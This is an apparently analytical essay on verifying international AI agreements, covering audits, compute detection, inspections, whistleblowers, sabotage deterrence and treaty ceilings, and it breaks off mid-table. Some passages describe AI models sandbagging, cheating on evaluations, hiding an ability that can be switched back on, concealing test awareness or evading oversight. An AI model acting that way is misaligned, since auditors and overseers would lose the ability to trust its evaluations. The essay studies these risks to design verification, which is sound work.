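The companies signed before setting any dates, then agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by January 31.

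If everyone keeps to this schedule, the auditors will be in place 93 days after the signing and the minimum standards 124 days after it. An auditor hired on the last permitted day could spend a month at a company before the standards exist. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Stan stresses that the pledges remain voluntary.

The Accord is modest evidence that an early commitment can get checks built sooner. The companies signed it without a timetable, but little more than two months later they had deadlines that outsiders can hold them to. OpenAI also cites the Accord as a reason for its embedded assessments. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilot meets the Accord's terms. Because the pilot is so restricted, this suggests that the terms are easy to meet.

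But the Accord doesn't cap training runs or capabilities, so a company that cheats gains little beyond saving auditors' fees and avoiding some embarrassment. If the pledges fail, Congress could turn them into law, whereas no legislature could pass a law binding both the United States and China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, already wants legislation that covers testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

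### California's SB 53

California went further in 2025 by putting part of this approach into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that under the act, AI companies design their own methods for managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims.

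The law responds to what the Carnegie report calls an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments considering an AI treaty face much the same choice. California started with rules that produce evidence and left stricter ones for later. An international agreement could begin the same way, with duties to report incidents and describe safety practices, which would burden a signatory much less than a cap on training.

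A year after the law passed, officials still have to decide which companies it should cover, how detailed the companies' safety plans must be, and how to sort through incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. California still lacks the evaluators it needs, even with legal authority over the companies it regulates, and two rival governments trying to verify an AI agreement would start with less than California has.

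New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, which will soon provide more experience, but none with a developer whose own government wants to help it cheat.

### Auditing a rival state

The current arrangements are all voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators in, and either could narrow or end that access. A treaty would need a right of access that the inspected side couldn't withdraw, and limits on that side's power to veto inspectors. OpenAI's power to screen Transluce's team is reasonable for a company protecting its secrets, but a state could use the same power to delay an inspection until it had moved the evidence.

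Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to audits under a US-China agreement than it is to audits now. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because it might help other developers. Beijing and Washington each want their own developers to win, so each would insist on heavier redactions in anything an auditor reported to the other. The two governments could ask a neutral body to see everything and publish only its conclusions. They would then have to accept its judgment on evidence that may have several plausible interpretations, and a suspicious government would be tempted to reject any conclusion it disliked.

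The results of capability tests can be secrets too. In a test of cyberattack skills, the verifier would learn which attacks the other side's model can carry out, and the other side would learn from the questions what the verifier is worried about. MIRI's proposal to run only mutually approved code in a sealed area could help, especially if the only output were a pass or a fail. But a pass or fail alone would make it hard to tell whether the model had cheated or sandbagged. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, was uninformative without a judgment about which attempts counted as cheating.

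A state could also train a model to hide an ability by failing particular tests, and keep a way to switch the ability back on. Auditors might bring out the hidden ability by training the model themselves, but they would need access to its weights, the secret a state would guard most closely.

Some practices from the American pilots would work well in a treaty. One is the evaluator's right to disclose what it asked for and didn't get, which reveals none of the other side's secrets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or disprove. A treaty could require such claims, for example that no AI system starts a training run without human approval. Evaluators could look for exceptions in a company's records without first measuring everything its models can do.

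### Whether slower progress would let tests catch up

MIRI agrees that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026, but says evaluation might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress at the frontier. If that is right, waiting for good tests before signing would be a mistake, because the agreement would create the conditions needed to develop them.

The reply is convincing for tests that go out of date. Suppose evaluators need nine months to write a set of hard tasks, time experts on them and fix the flaws. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, the tasks that models can handle become about six times as long in that time. If they double every seven months, the tasks become only about two and a half times as long, and a test designed with some room to spare would still be useful when it was ready.

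The argument for more time between models is less convincing for test recognition. More time with the same models would help researchers study the problem but might not solve it. If a model has already learned to hide its suspicion that it is being tested, delaying the next model won't change that.

The slowdown would also have to come before the better tests, so the parties could not use those tests to enforce it at first. They would need to begin with rules that auditors can check in other ways, such as rules on stated practices or the size of training runs. If one side secretly kept up its old pace, its best models would again become too capable for the tests, while the auditors kept examining the less capable models it had declared.

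## Whether the gap defeats an early commitment

An agreement signed soon would run for years without dependable checks, because chip counts are rough, the verification hardware isn't ready and audits rely on the developer's good faith. Premise 3 is that restraint can't last under these conditions, because one side will either cheat or leave when it suspects the other of cheating. How likely either outcome is depends on what a cheater stands to gain and how soon the other side would find out.

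### How good the odds of detection have to be

Suppose a government that secretly breaks a limit gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *S* if the other side catches it, compared with what it would get by complying. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* on average. Compliance pays when that sum is zero or less, which means

$$p \ge \frac{G}{G + S}$$

The chance of detection has to be at least 50 percent when *G* equals *S*, and at least 90 percent when *G* is nine times *S*.

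A fairly low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating if a country would lose more from being discovered than it would gain from cheating undetected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other never responds, and 1.0 if discovery sets off an open race. The gain from undetected cheating (*G*) is then 0.7 and the loss from discovery (*S*) is 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and no evidence establishes how much countries actually value each outcome.

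The gain from cheating will probably grow as AI improves, because a secret lead in more powerful systems is worth more. If *G* doubled every year in Gan's example and *S* stayed the same, the required chance of detection would rise from 32 percent at signing to 48 percent after one year, 65 percent after two and 79 percent after three. Verification tools would also improve over those years, but they would have to improve quickly to keep up. If *S* grew as fast as *G*, the required chance would stay at 32 percent. *S* could grow that fast, since a race between stronger systems would be worse for everyone, but this depends on whether the other side would really respond.

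A chance of detection high enough to deter a calculating government may still be too low to protect anyone from a reckless one. At 32 percent, a country that cheats anyway gets away with it 68 percent of the time. In Gan's model, cheating is discovered at random, at a rate that rises with spending on monitoring. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

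Reassuring the honest side is harder than deterring cheating. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing is cheating, and its checks had a 32 percent chance of catching a violation by now. If they have found nothing, Washington should lower its estimate only to about 15 percent. If the checks caught 90 percent of violations, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. So an agreement could collapse from suspicion even if its checks were good enough to deter both sides from cheating.

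A contributor to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a verified US-China slowdown, also worries more about collapse than about cheating. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* cites a co-author's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to respond, at around 20 percent. These are personal judgments, and *additional research for plan a* says team members had different intuitions about covert projects. Both estimates assume verification that an early commitment would lack, so an unverified agreement would probably do worse.

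### Whether discovery comes in time

A discovery is useful only if the other side can still act on it. The timing condition is

$$\text{detection lag} + \text{response time} < \text{breakout time}$$

A government can take a long time to respond to a report of a hidden data center. It has to decide whether to believe the report, choose what to do, and perhaps restart a research program that it stopped months ago.

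Take a state that hides 5,000 chips. With the speed and utilization used in the earlier examples, they perform 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the time of signing, the hidden cluster needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{18}} = 5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 579 \text{ days}$$

All these inputs are illustrative. If the other side takes 120 days to discover the run and respond, it has more than a year to spare. But suppose the compute needed for that capability halves every eight months, which is near the slow end of the published estimates. For a run that starts *t* months after signing, breakout time in days is

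$$579 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

It falls below 120 days after about 18 months, although the cheater has no more chips than before and the inspectors are no slower.

The result depends heavily on the size of the hidden cluster. The table varies that and leaves everything else alone.

| Hidden chips | Breakout time at signing | When it falls below 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2,900 days | after 37 months |
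| 5,000 | 579 days | after 18 months |
| 10,000 | 289 days | after 10 months |
| 20,000 | 145 days | after 2 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days | before signing |

Cutting detection time from 120 days to 60 would delay every date except the last by only eight months, or one halving period.

The small clusters are slow but also the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot undisguised facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. One image classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The 5,000-chip cluster in the example would draw about 5 megawatts. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

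Larger clusters are harder to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide even 100,000 chips if it actively concealed them. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. That would be about 100,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips Epoch AI counted, and the honest side in the example would already be too slow on the day of signing.

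The table may make the honest side's position look worse than it is, because it counts time only from the start of training. A state that first has to divert chips and build a site may reveal its violation months earlier. But a state that hid its chips before the agreement would give no such warning.

### Whether restraint slows its own clock

One objection is that a limit, if both sides obey it, slows the growth that makes the gap dangerous. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for starting early partly because a slowdown monitored by human inspectors would give the two countries years to develop better verification. In the worked example, if the agreement slowed research enough that compute needs halved every 16 months, the 5,000-chip cluster would stay above the 120-day line for about 36 months. That is longer than the 27 months in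 the fastest version of the rough schedule for verification hardware.

This assumes that the state is complying, which is what is in question. A state secretly training a forbidden model will probably also keep looking for better training methods, and it can use any it finds. Even compliance may not slow that research much, because a cap on large training runs leaves engineers free to try new methods on small models.

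Gan adds that the longer a pause lasts, the less time a follower would need to catch up by cheating, even if both countries have complied until then. In the model's main example, one country is six months ahead of the other. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating after one year then needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

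This makes the odds of timely detection worse. The monitoring that gives a 32 percent chance of catching a violation within 12 months gives only a 17 percent chance within 5.7 months. The countries can pay for more monitoring, but only until it costs one of them more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example they reach that point after 18.9 months. (The resemblance to the 18 months in the hidden-cluster example is a coincidence.)

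Other inputs give very different dates. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain worthwhile for 31.8 months of a planned 36-month pause, and by then the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. The agreement would never be worth starting if monitoring cost twice as much. Each month that governments need to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research would extend cooperation to 25.5 months, because it would make complying more valuable.

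Closely matched rivals have less time. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would need 4.4 months to catch up. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, those two countries could not sustain an agreement. The United States and China are not yet that closely matched, at least in computing power, since Epoch AI attributes only about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips to China.

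Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead would then matter only if the follower could use it decisively, such as by attacking the leader's research program. If it couldn't, the agreement would have much more time than these figures suggest.

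The parties could stop this clock by limiting new chips as well as training. However, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* favors building more compute during a well-run slowdown, so that developers have enough to use safer but less efficient methods. It calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would speed up the race if the deal failed. To limit this risk, Plan A would have the United States build its new data centers in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each country would find its data centers hard to defend and would destroy them rather than let its rival seize them. The countries could not build these data centers in the first months of an agreement.

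Restraint can slow AI progress, but a cap on training alone probably won't slow it enough for verification tools to catch up. The cap would also have to hold from the beginning, when those tools are weakest.

### Rules with little to gain from breaking them

Some rules, such as a duty to notify the other side of serious AI incidents, need almost no verification because a country gains little by breaking them. If a country would gain only a nineteenth as much from hiding an incident as it would lose if discovered, a 5 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter it.

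Sharing safety research may be easier still. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would benefit from exchanging AI tests and safeguards, partly because either could make the next breakthrough. A state might hold back its best work while using the other's, but that wouldn't put its rival in danger.

Such rules limit less, though, since two countries could report every incident on time while racing toward the same dangerous model. They may also fail when they matter most. A company whose AI agent deleted some customer files has little to hide from a foreign government. But a state whose unreleased model unexpectedly broke into a secure network would, by reporting it, reveal a capability its rival might not know about, so *G* would be much larger and silence more tempting.

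These agreements are still worth having, and they may be all that the current US-China talks can produce. But they don't show that an unverified cap on frontier training would survive.

### Fear of the technology

A government might also comply because it fears what it would be building. Wagman argues that neither the US nor China benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or evade oversight, so the two could agree to prevent catastrophe even if they agreed on little else. AI Frontiers points out that rogue agents or AI-enabled terrorism would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country had developed the technology.

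Fear lowers the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret project has a probability *q* of ending in a disaster that costs the cheater *L*, and otherwise earns it a benefit *B*. Its expected gain if nobody detects the project is

$$G = (1 - q)B - qL$$

The expected gain from cheating falls to zero when the probability of disaster, *q*, equals *B*/(*B* + *L*), where *B* is the benefit of success and *L* is the loss from disaster. If the loss would be nine times the benefit, a 10 percent risk is enough to make cheating pointless, even without inspectors.

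But the two governments have to roughly agree on the size of the risk. With the same stakes, a state that puts the risk at 2 percent would still expect to gain 80 percent of *B*. A state might also accept that the technology is dangerous in general but trust its own engineers to handle it. Neither government can inspect what the other believes, and public statements are a poor guide. A rival can't infer from Xi's and Trump's remarks about AI at the Shenzhen summit how large a risk either leader would take for a decisive lead.

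Fear of catastrophe can also make the threat of punishment less believable. When Gan assumes the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, an open race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A country that discovered a violation at the start would rather keep waiting than join that race. A cheater could foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then remains worthwhile only until month 10.4.

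Low risk isn't much better for the agreement. If an open race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the baseline monitoring is worthwhile for only about three days.

These results depend on racing being the only punishment. AI Frontiers suggests that a country could also use export controls to slow a rival that refused inspection. Such penalties could make *S* large without requiring the honest side to race, which it fears, so an early agreement should probably specify some at signing.

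### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, is a hard test of a ban without verification. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban the production of an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it allowed no inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain. In April 1974, two years after signing, it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network that worked on biological weapons and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. According to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet offensive program had been running since the convention began.

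Western governments had suspected a program, but in 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described one ten times larger than they had thought. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed this in 1992. *Nuclear blindness* recounts that the United States and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about the program in 1993, and that Western experts had been unable to visit some of its military facilities.

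It therefore took about 15 years from the founding of Biopreparat for the other side to learn the scale of the violation. If AI breakout times are similar to those in the examples, detection that late would be useless. Discovery also had few consequences for the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when Yeltsin admitted the violation.

The attempt to add verification later also went badly. In 1991 the treaty's members set up an expert group to study possible checks, and negotiators eventually drafted a protocol. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* explains that the United States withdrew its support in 2001, partly because it thought the protocol would create a false impression that an international body could verify compliance. Developing countries complained that the export controls discriminated against them.

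*A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023) reports that verification was sidelined for more than two decades, until members set up a new working group in December 2022. The treaty had been in force for 47 years by then. This is a warning for any AI agreement that leaves verification for later, because signing the ban did not make governments build the checks. The problem has also been getting harder. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the convention's future depends on matching the pace of biological innovation.

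The suspicion has also persisted. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* notes that nobody could independently confirm that countries had dismantled their earlier weapons programs. The United States has questioned for years whether Russia and China fully ended theirs, and Russia accuses the United States of doing forbidden research in other countries.

Yet the ban has 189 parties, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, which reviews a century of treaties on chemical and biological weapons, finds that they appear to have prevented large-scale warfare of either kind, despite the violations. The treaties may not be the only reason, because nuclear weapons also deterred such attacks and germs are hard to control on a battlefield.

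The United States gave up its offensive biological program in 1969 and 1970, before there was a treaty, and it stayed in the convention after learning how badly the Soviet Union had cheated. Premise 3 was half right in this case, because one side broke the ban but the ban survived.

An AI cap would probably fare worse than the ban on biological weapons. A secret stock of anthrax is of little use until somebody releases it, and a large attack would be hard to hide. A secret frontier model could be useful every day, for weapons research or for designing its own successor, without anyone outside noticing. The United States could also keep its word at little risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It is much less clear what would protect a country that had fallen far behind in AI.

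### Where premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is strongest when rivals who both want the lead agree to cap frontier training or capabilities for years. The gain from cheating is high and likely to rise, and a few thousand hidden chips may eventually be enough to break the cap. Without much better checks, such a cap will probably fail within a few years, possibly because the honest side withdraws. If a rival can already hide 100,000 chips, the cap could be unsafe from the start.

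The premise is weaker if the same cap lasts for a shorter period. In the 5,000-chip example, a 120-day detection and response time is fast enough for the first year and a half. Whether anyone could detect a small hidden cluster that quickly without new technology matters more than the exact breakout date.

The gap between AI capabilities and verification tools mostly does not prevent an early commitment to incident notices, shared tests and other rules that are easy to keep. Both sides can start on these now, though states may conceal the most revealing incidents.

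Bans on uses that both governments fear, such as using AI to make biological weapons, fall in between. The likely outcome resembles that of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in which most states comply, a determined cheater doesn't, and the others find out late. That may be acceptable for a rule whose main benefit is keeping most countries away from a weapon, but not for a rule meant to stop anyone from building a particular kind of model, because a single undetected violation would defeat it.

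## Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence as immediate checks

Governments have checked arms agreements for decades by sending inspectors, photographing sites from space and recruiting informants, and they could do the same for AI until verification tools work. This is a reason to doubt the fourth premise, that nothing available now can serve in the meantime. To work, these methods would have to expose a violation early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater gains a dangerous capability.

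*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can study satellite images, power use, customs records and bank transfers without the other side's permission, but it needs that permission to enter a data center or an AI company.

### What inspectors can do on site

Inspectors who count chips don't have to check every one on the declared list. If 100 of the 10,000 chips declared for a hall are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites.

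Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. Suppose a state promises to keep a hall of 20,000 chips switched off. A verifier abroad would need a signed report from every chip and would have to trust that nobody had stolen the signing keys. An inspector in the hall can see that the machines are off and check that the power meter isn't moving, which works whoever designed the chips, because no chip can train a model without power.

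Inspectors don't need a trusted chip to confirm that a hall is idle, but the host has to let them in repeatedly, because engineers could restart the machines an hour after a visit. Cameras and seals on the power supply would help. The host also loses the use of the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, leaving the hall's 20,000 chips idle would cost $960,000 a day.

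If the chips stay on, inspectors need to see more. They could read the code and job records themselves, so a trusted cluster wouldn't need to re-run the work. In the fullest version, which AI Frontiers calls "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the logs for suspicious activity. Embedded evaluators already have some of this access at Anthropic, but they don't work for a rival government.

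Inspectors with that much access could enforce rules that counting chips cannot check, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or on which skills developers may train. AI Frontiers argues that most of the necessary records already exist, because companies log their experiments and often their employees' screens and keystrokes. However, the companies control those records, and a government that wanted to cheat could order them to leave some work out. Inspectors inside a declared company would also learn little about a secret project elsewhere.

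### The price of access

The code that inspectors would read is one of the things a state most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest it may be comparable in sensitivity to the locations of nuclear weapons. A useful training method can be short enough to memorize, so an inspector could leak it even if their phone were taken away.

AI Frontiers argues that the secrets already leak because employees change jobs, companies share breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and foreign agents can bribe staff or hack networks. This may be true today, but a government would still hesitate to give foreign inspectors official, permanent access. Such access could also destabilize the agreement. In Gan's model, described earlier, cheating becomes worthwhile sooner when rivals are closely matched, and inspectors who took methods home would help the weaker side catch up.

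AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspections are a good precedent for counting chips but a weaker one for reading code. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build them, but one who reads training code learns much of how to build the model.

Governments could abuse inspections in other ways. An inspector could note where a data center is easiest to attack, or use an interview to recruit a spy. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from military sites, so that inspectors have no reason to enter the military sites. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to agreed questions and perhaps having citizens of third countries conduct them.

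The parties also need a procedure for handling unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues describe one that starts with a request for clarification, then moves to a closer investigation of the suspicious site, and then to more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A hostile government could make such demands just to slow its rival, so the parties should agree in advance on how much evidence a shutdown requires and who pays for it if the suspicion proves wrong.

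### Searching for hidden sites from outside

Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a meter across, and infrared images can reveal the heat that chips give off. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could respond by building its data centers underground or pumping their heat into a large body of water. Other governments could also look for unexplained electricity use, but a cheating state might put a data center inside a power plant.

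Small sites, such as the 5-megawatt cluster of 5,000 chips in the earlier example, are hard to find even without such tricks. They will get harder to find because the computing that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, chips made two years later would need only about 2 megawatts to provide the same computing power. Twenty such sites could work together on one large training run, and a government could easily afford it even if splitting the run added 30 percent to its cost.

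For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. Inspectors would compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips a country declares.

Suppose the records show that a country received a million chips, but it declares only 960,000. If 30,000 of the undeclared chips broke down, 10,000 remain unexplained, enough for two hidden clusters of 5,000. The agreement could keep the unexplained number small by requiring owners to show inspectors every broken chip before scrapping it.

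Customs data could reveal a sudden rise in imports of chips or cooling equipment, and banks could flag unusual purchases. The US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks buyers of American weapons before and after delivery, is a precedent. But a state could buy through shell companies, use older chips that nobody tracked, or make its own. Sales records are therefore much more useful for limiting a cheater's future supply than for finding chips it hid before signing.

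### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

A secret AI project needs people, and some of them may reveal it. Checks that rely on personnel need little preparation. But Baker and colleagues are doubtful about whistleblower programs because a violator may need only a few loyal accomplices, and the same doubt applies to interviews.

A state can watch its employees and tamper with their computers, so an anonymous telephone line isn't enough. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office guarded by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit wouldn't identify an informer. Employees would privately compare the state's declarations with what they know about their own work. A researcher who has never heard of a violation might notice that her project used far more chips than the state declared.

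Whistleblowers also need a reason to take the risk. Three whistleblowers exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. The firm settled for $415 million in 2016, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded the whistleblowers $83 million in 2018. An AI agreement could offer whistleblowers money and asylum. Paying only for reports that someone else can confirm would discourage false accusations.

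If *n* people know about a violation and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. The table uses those numbers, a hypothetical group of 20, and hypothetical reporting rates.

| People who know | If 1 in 100 would report in a year | If 1 in 1,000 would |
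|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | over 99.9% | 71% |

Even in the favorable case with 287 people, the chance of a report within the first four months is only about 62 percent.

The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that the real rates could be far lower. Biopreparat had at least 30,000 employees, and about 15 years passed before a defector revealed its scale, which amounts to one such revelation in roughly 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, the chance that one of 287 people would expose a secret AI project within a year is about 0.06 percent. The comparison is pessimistic, since many Biopreparat employees probably didn't know the full purpose of their work, and the treaty gave them no inspectors to talk to. But a state that plans to cheat can also hide the purpose of the work from its staff and choose people with families it can threaten.

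Interviews might expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. Inspectors can ask several employees the same questions separately and look for contradictions. This works better against a large group because all its members have to remember the same false story. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

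AI may weaken all these checks by reducing the number of people a project needs. In the table's favorable case, shrinking a team from 287 people to 20 would lower the chance that someone reports a violation from 94 to 18 percent. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring that AI systems that work as engineers be trained to report violations. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

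### National intelligence

Spies, intercepted messages and hacking don't depend on the host's permission, so a government could keep using them if the other side expelled its inspectors. They have worked in nuclear verification, where the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries in an AI agreement could benefit because the United States and China each have a strong reason to watch the other.

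Intelligence findings are hard to share, though. An agency that publishes an intercepted message may lose its source, but if it keeps the message secret, other governments can't check its claim. Disputes over the evidence would leave the honest side less time to respond. The United States and China also don't have equal opportunities to spy on each other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) predicts that Chinese AI companies will be much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although many Chinese companies publish their models.

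### Which violations are hardest to hide

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would know about each type of violation. The ranking below runs from the hardest violation to hide to the easiest, assuming that inspectors have full access to declared sites. It is a rough judgment based partly on those lists.

| Violation | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Building a secret site for 100,000 new chips | Builders, suppliers, sales records, power use, satellites |
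| Forbidden training in an inspected data center | Inspectors, job records, engineers, data center staff |
| Falsifying a model's test results | The testers and their managers |
| Using a few thousand chips hidden before signing | A small staff, intelligence |
| Developing better training methods on small machines | A few researchers |

It is possible to hide the first of these, but the cheater has to fool several independent checks for months or years. Premise 4 is probably wrong for violations of that size, but it is much closer to the truth for a small cluster that loyal staff set up before the agreement.

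How well these checks work also depends on what the agreement limits. If it caps the number of chips a country owns, the verifier only has to find undeclared clusters, and inspections and sales records are well suited to that. A cap on the size of training runs is harder to verify because a state could break it with chips it has declared, so the verifier would also need to know what those chips are doing.

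### Restraint through threatened sabotage

A government that can't get inspectors in could rely on spying and threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open attacks on data centers. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival's project succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to strike back.

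Frontier AI is vulnerable to this kind of threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that the largest data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

The threat works only if states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that states would recognize when a rival was nearing the critical threshold.

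Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects and one is a real bid for dominance. If its rival's spies flag 90 percent of real bids but also 10 percent of harmless projects, they would raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and each could lead to an attack.

Critics also worry about escalation. A spy who monitors a project can also steal from it, and a state that expects sabotage may decide to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that a clear ladder of responses reduces them. This defense is reasonable if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but less convincing if both countries are keeping an agreement, because one mistaken attack could then start the race that the agreement had prevented.

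Another question is what would trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, fully autonomous AI research, and argue that deterrence can also work with vague lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But the automation of research is harder to notice than a blackout because it happens gradually inside a company. Even with insiders' data on Anthropic, METR could not say whether the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and a foreign spy agency would probably know less.

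MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined program. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss a further objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its program as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a state racing ahead, because it would have to spend heavily on protection.

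Hendrycks and colleagues think agreed checks are still needed alongside spying and sabotage. They regard treaties without verification as toothless and would use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. This is probably the best use of the threat, because a state that fears for its data centers has a reason to admit inspectors, and their reports would make an attack on a harmless project less likely.

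## Temporary freezes and ceilings

Inspectors can already confirm that a data center is switched off, but they can't reliably tell what a running one is doing. Until they can, governments could adopt a temporary limit that is simple enough to check now. Governments may fear only a few kinds of AI model, but nobody has dependable tests for those. A ban on all large training runs is easier to check, and a ban on running certain chips at all is easier still, though both would also stop plenty of harmless work.

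### A draft treaty with very low ceilings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a full draft treaty along these lines. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto decisions by its technical body. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

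| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
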